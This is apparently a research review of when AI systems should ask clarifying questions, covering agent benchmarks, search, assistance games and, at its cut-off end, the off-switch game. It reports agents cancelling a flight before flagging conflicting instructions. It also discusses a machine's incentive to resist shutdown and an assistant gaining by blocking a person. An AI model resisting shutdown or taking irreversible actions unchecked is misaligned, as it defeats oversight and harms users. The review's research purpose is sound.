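CLARITI recovered three quarters of the success lost when details were missing. It succeeded on three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5, so the two were about equally effective, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26.4% were about error information, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. The importance weights came from the same pool of issues as the test, which may have given CLARITI a slight advantage.

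Without the answerability reward, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. Their figures only partly support this. The share of questions that the full issue could answer fell slightly, from 37.3% with the complete version of CLARITI to 34.1% without the reward. GPT-5 nano's share was 33.9%, yet its questions still raised success to 29.6%. Something else about CLARITI's questions must have changed too.

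### When more questions don't help

More questions don't reliably lead to better results. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared question sets of different sizes from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. As the number of questions grew, success often levelled off or fell, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. This may be partly because models ask more questions about issues that are harder to fix anyway. The financial tables provide a more direct comparison, since the same untrained model scored 0.177 when it had to ask every time and 0.312 when it never asked. But the model used a fixed template for its questions, so the comparison mainly shows the harm done by poor questions.

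Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reduced the number of questions by training a small model to ask on behalf of a customer-service agent. They rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the likelihood of the customer's true goal. Averaged over retail and airline customers, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks with no questions, 14.9% when the untrained model asked 4.2 times per task, and 17.8% when the trained model asked 1.3 times.

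In another version, a language model rated the quality of each question, and the trained model earned rewards for highly rated ones. It asked questions 2.9 times per task, and success fell to 13.2%. A question can therefore receive a high rating and still be of little use to the agent. These differences are small, however. With only 50 airline tasks, the improvement amounts to one or two more tasks completed per run.

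### Simulated users and removed details

Language models played the users in all three training projects, and the user's behaviour affects what a model learns. Deng and colleagues point out that if a simulated customer reveals everything when asked any question, a model can earn high rewards by asking vague questions. Their simulated customer therefore disclosed a detail only when asked a specific, relevant question. A real customer might volunteer more, misunderstand the question or lose patience. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user was cooperative and accurate, and leave tests with real people to future work.

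The missing details were often artificial too. In the software tests, GPT-5 deleted information that the original author had thought worth including. People writing for a colleague usually leave out what they expect the colleague to know or work out. Deleted details may therefore be more important than the ones people omit, which would make questions look more useful than they are. Every deleted detail also has a correct value, whereas a real user may not have decided on one yet. The researchers checked by hand whether 50 of the shortened issues were plausible, but this doesn't show that people would leave out the same details.

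The proportion of unclear requests also affects the results. Half of Matsnev's tasks were underspecified. If the share in practice is much lower, an agent that asks about the same proportion of clear requests will ask far more unnecessary questions for each useful one.

### Asking when a mistake would matter

Most of these tests measure whether a model asks about requests that someone has labelled unclear, not whether it asks more readily when a wrong guess would do more damage. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other differs in a single respect that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail, conflicting instructions or a failed tool. The agent gets credit only if it completes the first task and either refuses the second or asks for clarification,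 so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models handled the safe tasks correctly 80.6% of the time and the others 59.1% of the time. On average, they got about 51% of pairs right when the request was missing a detail and about 39% when the action itself was ambiguous. This fits the earlier evidence that agents detect missing information more easily than vague wording.

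About half of the tasks involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, while the others only asked for information. If agents took the consequences of mistakes into account, they should have stopped more readily before making a change, but they didn't. Among the tasks where they should have stopped, they did so in 58.5% of those that involved a change and 61.8% of those that didn't, a difference too small to be meaningful.

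This is the most direct evidence that agents don't adjust their caution to the stakes, but whether an action changes something is a crude measure of stakes. Deleting a scratch file hardly matters, while giving wrong information can be harmful. The benchmark also counts a refusal and a clarification request as equally correct, so an agent that never asks could still do well, and its scores don't show how often agents asked when asking was the best response.

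On the tasks where models should have stopped, later Claude models improved by 13 percentage points and later Gemini models by 22, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became worse at stopping but better at completing tasks. Liu and colleagues ran these tests in the first half of 2026, so the results don't cover models released since.

Many agents noticed the problem but failed to stop. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received the relevant information from a tool. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, by which point asking could no longer save the original booking.

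## Clarifying questions in search

People who use a search engine often can't say exactly what they need, because they are looking for something they don't yet know. A page of ten links lets them look around and work it out. A voice assistant that reads out one answer, or a chatbot that writes one paragraph, gives them much less to choose from, so a wrong guess about the query matters more. Both problems give designers a reason to make search systems ask clarifying questions.

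### What reference librarians ask

Librarians were negotiating with searchers long before computers did. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed librarians and information specialists whose clients included engineers and chemists. He described four levels of need:

1. **Visceral:** a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to put into words.
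2. **Conscious:** a rambling mental description of the problem.
3. **Formalised:** a clear statement of the question.
4. **Compromised:** the question as the person puts it to the library, recast to suit what they think its files can deliver.

People tend to begin with the compromised question. One person asked for an address from a directory, and the enquiry became a search on moulds. Another asked whether a certain place existed, and turned out to need information on rat repellents. A skilled librarian works back to the formalised need, or even the conscious one, before starting to search.

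Some of a librarian's questions are about what the client's words mean. When a client asked for material on "contact terminals", the librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones before learning that he meant the wrapped type. Librarians also ask about the client's purpose and background, how the enquiry fits the library's files, and what sort of answer would be acceptable. Most of the librarians Taylor interviewed thought purpose was critical, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they want it.

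Taylor acknowledged that no quantitative data existed on these negotiations. His evidence consists of librarians' accounts of their own work, so it doesn't show how often their questions led to better results.

### Why a query may leave out what matters

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, extended Taylor's idea to computer search. They argued that a search begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge" (ASK), in which the person recognises that they don't know enough to solve a problem but usually can't specify what they need to know.

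Most search systems of the time looked for the documents that best matched the query. Belkin and colleagues objected that this treats a query as a description of the ideal document, even though the person writing it lacks the knowledge that document would contain. If solving an engineer's problem depends on a concept the engineer has never heard of, the query won't mention it, and the most useful documents may rank low.

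Belkin and colleagues proposed asking people to describe their problem instead of the information they wanted. A program would then turn the description into a network of related words and use it to choose a search strategy. In a study of 35 people, they judged that best-match retrieval suited only two. They based this on the structure of each person's problem and did not compare search results.

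*A Theoretical Framework for Conversational Search* (2017), by Filip Radlinski and Nick Craswell, proposes a small set of properties that a search system would need to hold this kind of conversation. Users should be able to reveal what they need over several turns, and the system should reveal what it can do and what its collection contains. Either side should be able to take the initiative, which allows the system to ask questions, and the system should remember what has happened so far. Telling users what the collection contains could reduce the guesswork behind Taylor's compromised questions.

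The framework describes a possible system but doesn't measure whether its questions would help. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) criticises such theories because they are often based on a few transcripts.

### Ambiguous and faceted queries

Search researchers distinguish ambiguous queries from faceted ones. "Dog heat" is ambiguous because it could refer to dogs in hot weather or to a female dog's fertile period. A faceted query has one meaning but is underspecified, because the searcher could be interested in any of several aspects. Someone who types "East Ridge High School" may want its address, exam results or sports programme.

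As with other ambiguous requests, the best question about an ambiguous query usually lists the likely meanings. The aspects of a faceted query are harder to list, and the searcher may want more than one, so an open question is often better, such as "What information about East Ridge High School are you looking for?" But an open question takes more effort to answer, and if Taylor and Belkin are right, the searcher may not have a ready answer.

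### How Qulac works

Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, built a data set called Qulac to measure how much such questions improve search results. Testing each new system on live users would be slow, so they collected questions and answers in advance:

1. They took 198 queries from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Of these, 141 were faceted and 57 ambiguous.
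2. They split each query into its separate meanings or aspects, which they called facets in both cases. This gave 762 facets, each representing a person with a different need.
3. Crowd workers looked through three pages of search results for each query, as well as the search engine's suggested completions, and wrote questions that might reveal what the searcher wanted.
4. Two experts removed invalid and duplicate questions and added new ones for facets that the others had missed. This left 2,639 questions.
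5. Other crowd workers imagined having one of the needs and answered one question at a time, which produced 10,277 question-answer pairs.

TREC's assessors had already marked which documents were relevant to each facet. A researcher could therefore choose a question, look up the answer, run the search again and see whether the ranking improved.

The search program simply added the words of the question and answer to the original query and looked for documents that used similar words.

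### What the gain from one good question means

With the original query alone, the top result was relevant 19.3% of the time. After the best available question and its answer, this rose to 49.9%, an increase of 158%. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 170%, which matches a different measure of the top result.)

An oracle chose the questions by trying each available one with its answer and keeping the one that gave the best new ranking. A real system can't do this because it has to choose a question before it receives the answer, so the 158% is an upper limit for this set of questions and this search program.

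The oracle also benefited from luck. Each query had about 13 questions, and some improved the ranking just because they happened to contain useful words. In one example from the same data, the query was "all men are created equal" and the person wanted to know about the drafting of the Declaration of Independence. The system asked whether they wanted to learn about Thomas Jefferson, and they said no. The ranking improved anyway, because Jefferson's name appears in many documents about the Declaration.

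Aliannejadi and colleagues also trained a neural network, NeuQS, to choose questions without seeing the answers. They tested it on an expanded version of the data with artificial multi-turn conversations, so the figures differ somewhat from those above. The second measure in the table, nDCG@20, gives the top 20 results a single score from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents near the top.

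| How the system chose a question | Top result relevant | nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 18.4% | 0.147 |
| Oracle picking the worst question | 14.5% | 0.148 |
| Simple rule that predicts search quality | 25.5% | 0.181 |
| NeuQS | 26.6% | 0.186 |
| Oracle picking the best question | 38.2% | 0.208 |

NeuQS achieved about 40% of the oracle's improvement in the top result, and the simple rule did almost as well. NeuQS's questions improved the ranking for 45% of facets and worsened it for 19%.

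Some of the failures followed sensible exchanges. When a searcher wanted to know how to do the "sit and reach test", the system asked whether they wanted to know how to perform it. They said yes, and the ranking became much worse. Aliannejadi and colleagues suggest this happened because the question and answer shared no words with the relevant documents.

### When an answer makes the results worse

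In *Analysing the Effect of Clarifying Questions on Document Ranking in Conversational Search*, Krasakis, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2020) examined this problem by sorting Qulac's answers into types. Using a similar word-matching program, they compared the ranking after each exchange with the ranking for the original query.

| Answer | Number of exchanges | Change in nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 364 | +7.9% |
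| "Yes" with more detail | 1,275 | +16.0% |
| "No" alone | 580 | −18.5% |
| "No" with more detail | 3,791 | +20.5% |
| Other, one word | 47 | −4.0% |
| Other, longer | 1,729 | +11.8% |
| "I don't know" | 346 | −11.7% |

More than half of the answers contained a "no", so the guesses in the questions were usually wrong. The questions still helped overall because most people went on to say what they did want. But these people were crowd workers whose job was to write answers, and real searchers might only say "no".

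Performance dropped after a bare "no" because the program added the rejected question's words to the query. Krasakis and colleagues avoided this with a few rules, such as ignoring the exchange when the answer was a bare "no" and using only the answer when it was detailed. On 40 held-out queries, nDCG@20 was 0.148 with no question, 0.166 when the program used every exchange in full (a 12% gain), and 0.171 with the rules (a 16% gain). The oracle's gain on the same measure, after one question, was 49%. The comparison is rough because the queries differ, but the lower figures better indicate what an ordinary question achieved with this kind of program.

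Later researchers used ClariQ, a larger collection of questions created for a 2020 competition. Each conversation has three turns: a query, a clarifying question and an answer. Mass, Cohen and colleagues (2021) report in *Conversational Search with Mixed-Initiative* that the winning system placed 87% of the suitable questions among its top 30 candidates. This measures how well a system finds relevant questions, not how well it decides whether to ask one. Their own system always asked, and they left deciding when to ask for future work.

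Sekulić, Łajewska and colleagues labelled 150 exchanges from ClariQ in *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search* (2024). In 32% of them, neither the question nor the answer contained anything useful to add to the query. For example, a person looking for information on hobby stores was asked whether they wanted opening hours, and said no. The answer rules something out, as Sekulić and colleagues acknowledge, but search programs of the time had little use for this. The other 68% contained something useful, most often in the answer.

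They then tested a system with a much stronger ranking program than those in the earlier studies. It asked a question at every turn and used only the parts of the exchange that a classifier judged useful. The system found 12% more of the relevant passages in its top 1,000 results, but nDCG@5, which measures the quality of the top five, rose only from 0.350 to 0.358. When the program used exchanges that the classifier had judged useless, the quality of the top three results was 13% lower than without a question.

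Current assistants can read a whole conversation and recognise that "no" rules something out, so they needn't suffer the same losses. But a useless question still takes up the searcher's time. Many earlier systems skipped the decision of whether to ask, and researchers are now working on it. *CIR at iKAT SCAI 2026* (2026), for example, explores how to predict whether a query needs clarification.

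### How people react to the questions

Aliannejadi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Johannes Kiesel and others, which found that users of voice search liked being prompted for clarification. In 2020, Microsoft researchers released MIMICS, a larger collection of data on how people using the Bing search engine responded to clarifying questions with clickable answers. A click shows that someone was willing to engage with the question, but not that they found what they needed.

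*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore a topic and improved their searches, while poor questions hindered them.

Their own experiment, published in November 2026, found a drawback even to good questions. They gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. In one case, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

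| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were happier and found the questions useful, but they checked the recommendations less carefully. They accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% otherwise. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel they have settled that part of the task. This resembles the survey interview in which both parties thought they had understood each other, but here the assistant had understood the preference and overlooked the deadline.

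The experiment can't show whether the question itself made people less careful, because people who were asked one also received recommendations that fitted their preferences. The other group received random options, which gave them more reason to request changes. The decisions had no real consequences, and the researchers had selected the questions for quality. The assistant was giving advice rather than ranking search results, but many people now use chatbots for both.

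### Showing several answers instead

A search engine can also handle an unclear query by showing results for several meanings or aspects at once. A results page for "dog heat" could include one article on heatstroke and another on breeding, and the searcher could pick the right one at a glance. TREC originally created the queries in Qulac to test this approach, known as diversification.

The Qulac experiments compared asking a question to showing an ordinary ranking, not a deliberately varied one, so they don't show that asking is better than diversifying the results. They do suggest that asking is less valuable when people can see more results. The oracle's question improved the score by 173% for the top result, 86% for the top five and 49% for the top 20.

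Suppose a query has four possible meanings, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A voice assistant that answers only the most likely one will be right 40% of the time. A screen that shows a result for each of the three most likely meanings will include the right one 90% of the time. A clarifying question could then help only the remaining 10% of searchers, but everyone would have to answer it.

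Variety is also better when people don't yet know what they want. They may be unable to answer a question about their needs but still recognise a useful document when they see one. Belkin and colleagues describe THOMAS, an early program by Robert Oddy that let people search without writing a query. It showed them documents and used their reactions to decide what to show next. *Knowledge-based Conversational Search* (2019) similarly argues that conversational systems should support browsing, which helps people with vague needs learn what a collection contains.

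Asking is better when the system can give only one answer, when each possible answer is long, or when there are too many meanings to cover. It is also better when acting on the wrong answer would have serious consequences, for the same reasons as in spoken dialogue systems.

A system can also combine the two approaches. Aliannejadi and colleagues cite research by Makoto Kato and Katsumi Tanaka which found that, on small screens, it is more effective to show results for one aspect of a query and suggest further searches for the others. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a chatbot that shows its current answer in one column and its clarifying questions in another. Users can read the answer straight away if their question is simple, or respond to the clarifying questions to refine it if they are less sure.

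## Assistance games: helping a person whose goals are unknown

Most of the systems described so far had a fixed measure of success. In an assistance game, the machine doesn't know what the person values and has to find out while helping. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model was an early version, but it treated the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model, usually called CIRL, in which the person is a second player who may have a reason to teach the machine.

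### Why the robot shouldn't want coffee

A robot that watches a person every morning could use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer that the person wants coffee. If the robot then took the inferred reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by making the person's reward the robot's objective from the start, whatever that reward turns out to be. The objective stays the same as the robot watches the person and updates its estimate of what they want.

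A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person acts as well as possible, as though nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches a robot little, because they never show it where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. A better teacher would explain these things, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL doesn't allow for explanations or questions, since the robot only watches.

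### The elements of the game

A CIRL game has two players, a person and a robot. The full definition specifies:

- **States:** the possible situations in the world, which both players can see.
- **Actions:** one set for the person and another for the robot.
- **Transitions:** the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- **Reward parameters:** the possible values of θ (theta), which stands for the person's preferences. Only the person sees the true value, and it stays the same throughout the game.
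- **Reward function:** a number for each combination of state, actions and θ. Both players receive this same number.
- **Starting probabilities:** how likely each combination of initial state and θ is. Both players know these.
- **Discount factor:** how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy can use only the states and actions it has observed, not the rewards, so the person's behaviour is the robot's evidence about θ.

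Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal. Economists study a related problem in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has their own desires. In CIRL, the robot's only shortcoming is that it lacks information.

### From two players to one

An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected reward. Finding such a pair is extremely hard in a general cooperative game, because each player may have private observations and has to reason about the other's. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ.

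The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, otherwise make paperclips". The person applies the rule to their actual preferences. The coordinator sees the resulting action and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. This turns the two-player game into a POMDP with one decision-maker, in which θ is the hidden part of the state. If the world has 100 states and θ has 10 possible values, the POMDP has 1,000 states.

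The robot has the same evidence about θ as the coordinator, so it can hold the same belief. The best action depends only on the current state and that belief, so the robot can forget the details of the history and remember only its belief.

The POMDP may still be very hard to solve, because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. With three possible actions for the person and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a more efficient method that uses the person's full knowledge of the game.

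### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a two-turn game. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At first, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

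On its turn, the robot has nothing more to learn, so it should act as if θ were equal to *m*, the average value of θ under its belief. The expected value is 90(1 − *m*) for 90 staples and 90*m* for 90 paperclips. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. The mixed batch is therefore best when *m* is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the person ignores the robot and makes whatever they value most. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. When the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. This suits most people who prefer staples, but not someone who hardly cares. If θ is 0.49, the person does better to make one of each:

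| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. This works even if the robot expects the person to ignore it. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot would infer that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each.

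Making one of each is worthwhile whenever 51 is more than both 92(1 − θ), the total from making only staples, and 92θ, the total from making only paperclips. This holds when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554, which are the limits in the optimal solution. The expected total in this game rises only from 69.0 to 69.3, because θ falls in this range about 11% of the time.

Teaching also helped in a simulated navigation task, where the person steered a robot around a map before the robot acted alone. In one example, a simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher, also simulated, visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot lost less reward through mistaken estimates after watching the teacher.

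### Where asking comes in

CIRL has no special action for asking a question. A modeller can include questions among the robot's actions and answers among the person's, but evaluates them like any other action. As in spoken dialogue systems, asking is worthwhile only when the answer is expected to improve later rewards by more than the penalty for asking. The robot may get the same information by watching, waiting, or trying something and seeing whether the person corrects it.

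In the office-supplies example, a question can quickly lose most of its value. Suppose the robot could ask for the exact value of θ and get a true answer. Before the person has made anything, the robot's best choice is to make 50 of each item, worth 50. Knowing θ would raise the expected value of its turn to about 67.8, so the answer is worth about 17.8. Once the robot has seen the person make two items while ignoring the robot, it can expect 67.5 without asking, and the answer would add only about 0.3. The robot knows only whether θ is above or below 0.5, but asking would no longer be worthwhile if it reduced the total value by 1.

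*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) turns this principle into a procedure that accounts for the burden of both asking and answering. A language model proposes several questions based on a summary of the agent's current belief, and the agent uses simulated answers to choose the best one. Like Quartet, the earlier dialogue system, the agent considers only one question ahead.

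### Asking only what matters to the task

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares assistance games with a more common design in which one part of a system works out the reward function and another part then acts on it. In an assistance game, a single planner does both, so it can decide when to ask.

In an interview with the podcast TalkRL, Shah gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and out of contact. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A system that must learn the reward function before it acts can't form this plan. The plan also keeps Alice's options open, which Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, in *Assistance with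 large language models*, describe as preserving option value.

The single planner also avoids irrelevant questions. A household robot that tried to learn someone's whole reward function might ask what colour they would paint their house, or where they would hide if Martians invaded, because the answers would reveal something about their preferences. A robot that plans its actions at the same time can predict which answers it won't need, and can ask later if that changes. It may also be able to help without asking, for example by fetching the mixing bowl when it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie.

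Shah and colleagues also show that the two designs are equivalent if all communication comes before any action. The advantage of assistance therefore comes from mixing learning with action, not just from being uncertain about the reward. Shah acknowledges that the argument concerns ideal agents and doesn't explain how to build one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to get similar behaviour from the language model GPT-3 by training it to imitate examples of people asking for clarification, rather than to calculate what an answer would be worth. It gave exactly correct answers to 16.1% of vague questions, compared with 14.0% for a version that couldn't ask. It didn't ask for clarification on 44.6% of the vague questions. A more balanced set of examples reduced this to 7.1%, but accuracy on vague questions fell to 13.1%, perhaps because the set contained far fewer examples of direct answers.

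### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Earlier researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

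A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the shared score also depended on what the person did. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting.

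Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from decision:

1. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
2. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose a promising one.
3. During training, the network learns from the true plan, the person's actual moves and the choices that the search favoured.

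A simulated builder plays the person during training. The table shows how well different assistants helped a simulated builder with new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
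| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human assistant. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

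The assistant achieved this without asking any questions, since the players could see each other's actions but had no other way to communicate. When a person outlined a foundation, the assistant dug out the middle. When it had built the walls one block too high and the person removed one extra block, it removed the others. The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful help, but it didn't test clarification requests. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a chat assistant trained in a similar game would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, but they leave this to future work.

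### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

An optimal CIRL solution assumes the players can coordinate their policies before the game. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how two players could instead learn to cooperate through practice. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Unlike the robot in CIRL, it then sees the reward. The players start without a common language, so the person's actions must both earn rewards and signal what the person wants.

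Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ such pairs. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible total in the long run, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

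Their algorithms reach this limit. The average shortfall from the 63% target shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, so 10,000 times as many rounds reduce it about tenfold. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to *T*^(−1/2), and the same increase reduces the shortfall about a hundredfold. The person follows a plan that rarely changes, while the assistant adapts quickly to each change and learns a separate response to each of the person's actions.

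These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, which real users are unlikely to do. Each round is also limited to one action and one response. Longer tasks in which the preference stays fixed, like baking Alice's pie, remain an open problem.

### What if the model of the person is wrong?

A robot can learn about someone's preferences from their behaviour only if it assumes some connection between the two. If it assumes the wrong one, it can draw false conclusions from accurate observations.

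Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in their navigation task by varying how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be. The robot did best when it expected the person to act well but imperfectly. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and one that expects perfection learns less than it could, because many preferences lead to the same best route and the person has no way to show which one they have.

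Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders with real people. Two builders trained only to score well predicted human actions poorly and built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. Assistants trained with these two performed worst when paired with the full range of simulated builders. Builders that only imitated recorded human play predicted people's actions well but worked too slowly. The best builder combined imitation with planning and built 26% in three minutes. The assistant that helped the 16 participants had trained with this builder.

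Human data can therefore reduce the problem, at least in Minecraft. The recordings came from only five people over 18 sessions, which was enough for a game in which every builder copied a visible plan. People's behaviour is probably harder to predict when they have no plan to follow.

CIRL assumes that people know what they want, but they may not. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot helping someone who is still learning their own preferences by trying different options, in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A robot that expects near-optimal choices could mistake an experiment for a settled preference. They also found that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because a different way of choosing may reveal more to the robot about what they have learned. Asking may not solve this problem, since the person may not have an answer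 yet, like many of the library users Taylor described.

One reply is that an assistance game is a tool for analysis, not a realistic description of people. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell agreed that one benefit of assistance games is that they make designers notice how hard it is to specify what they want. According to a newsletter summary, *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, he sees CIRL as defining what it would mean for a person and an AI system to act rationally together, and accepts that it clearly differs from reality in some ways. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but a system built with a poor model of its user may still ask at the wrong times.

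Other researchers have tried to avoid inferring goals altogether. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed a robot that increases a person's ability to control their environment. In one of their examples, a robot that tries to infer the person's goal opens the wrong door. Their proposed robot would open two doors that lead to different places, and leave shut a third that is too small for the person and a fourth that leads nowhere new. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends this approach to more complex environments, and assumes only that the person takes actions, not that they are pursuing a goal efficiently. Such a robot can help without a model of what the person wants, but it has no direct reason to ask them.

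## Whether uncertainty gives a machine reason to defer before acting

An assistance game can run for many steps and allow any number of actions. The off-switch game reduces it to one decision, whether a machine should act on its own judgement or let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used it to study how a machine might come to accept shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee in co-author Stuart Russell's example, has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

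Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. In 2015, Nate Soares and others tried to achieve this by adjusting the machine's goal, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead considered a machine that aims at whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is. This uncertainty may give it a reason to defer, which means leaving the choice to the person.

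### The game and its theorem

The machine is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. The person knows *U*, while the machine has only a belief about it. The machine moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the person, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Both players receive the same payoff:

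| Machine's move | If the person would allow the action | If the person would switch the machine off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*. A rational person allows every action that is worth at least 0 and stops every other one. The formula then becomes

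Δ = min{P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]}.

The first term is the benefit the machine would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the machine never loses by waiting for a rational person. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better than acting at once or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this theorem to the result that free information never hurts an ideal reasoner, since the person's decision reveals whether *U* is positive.

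The theorem depends on the link between the person's decision and *U*. If a random power cut decided whether the action went ahead, waiting would never be better than the best alternative.

Suppose an assistant is considering cancelling a subscription its user seems to have stopped using. Cancelling is worth 10 with probability 0.8, but there is a 0.2 probability that the user still needs the subscription, in which case cancelling is worth −20.

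- **Acting at once:** 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
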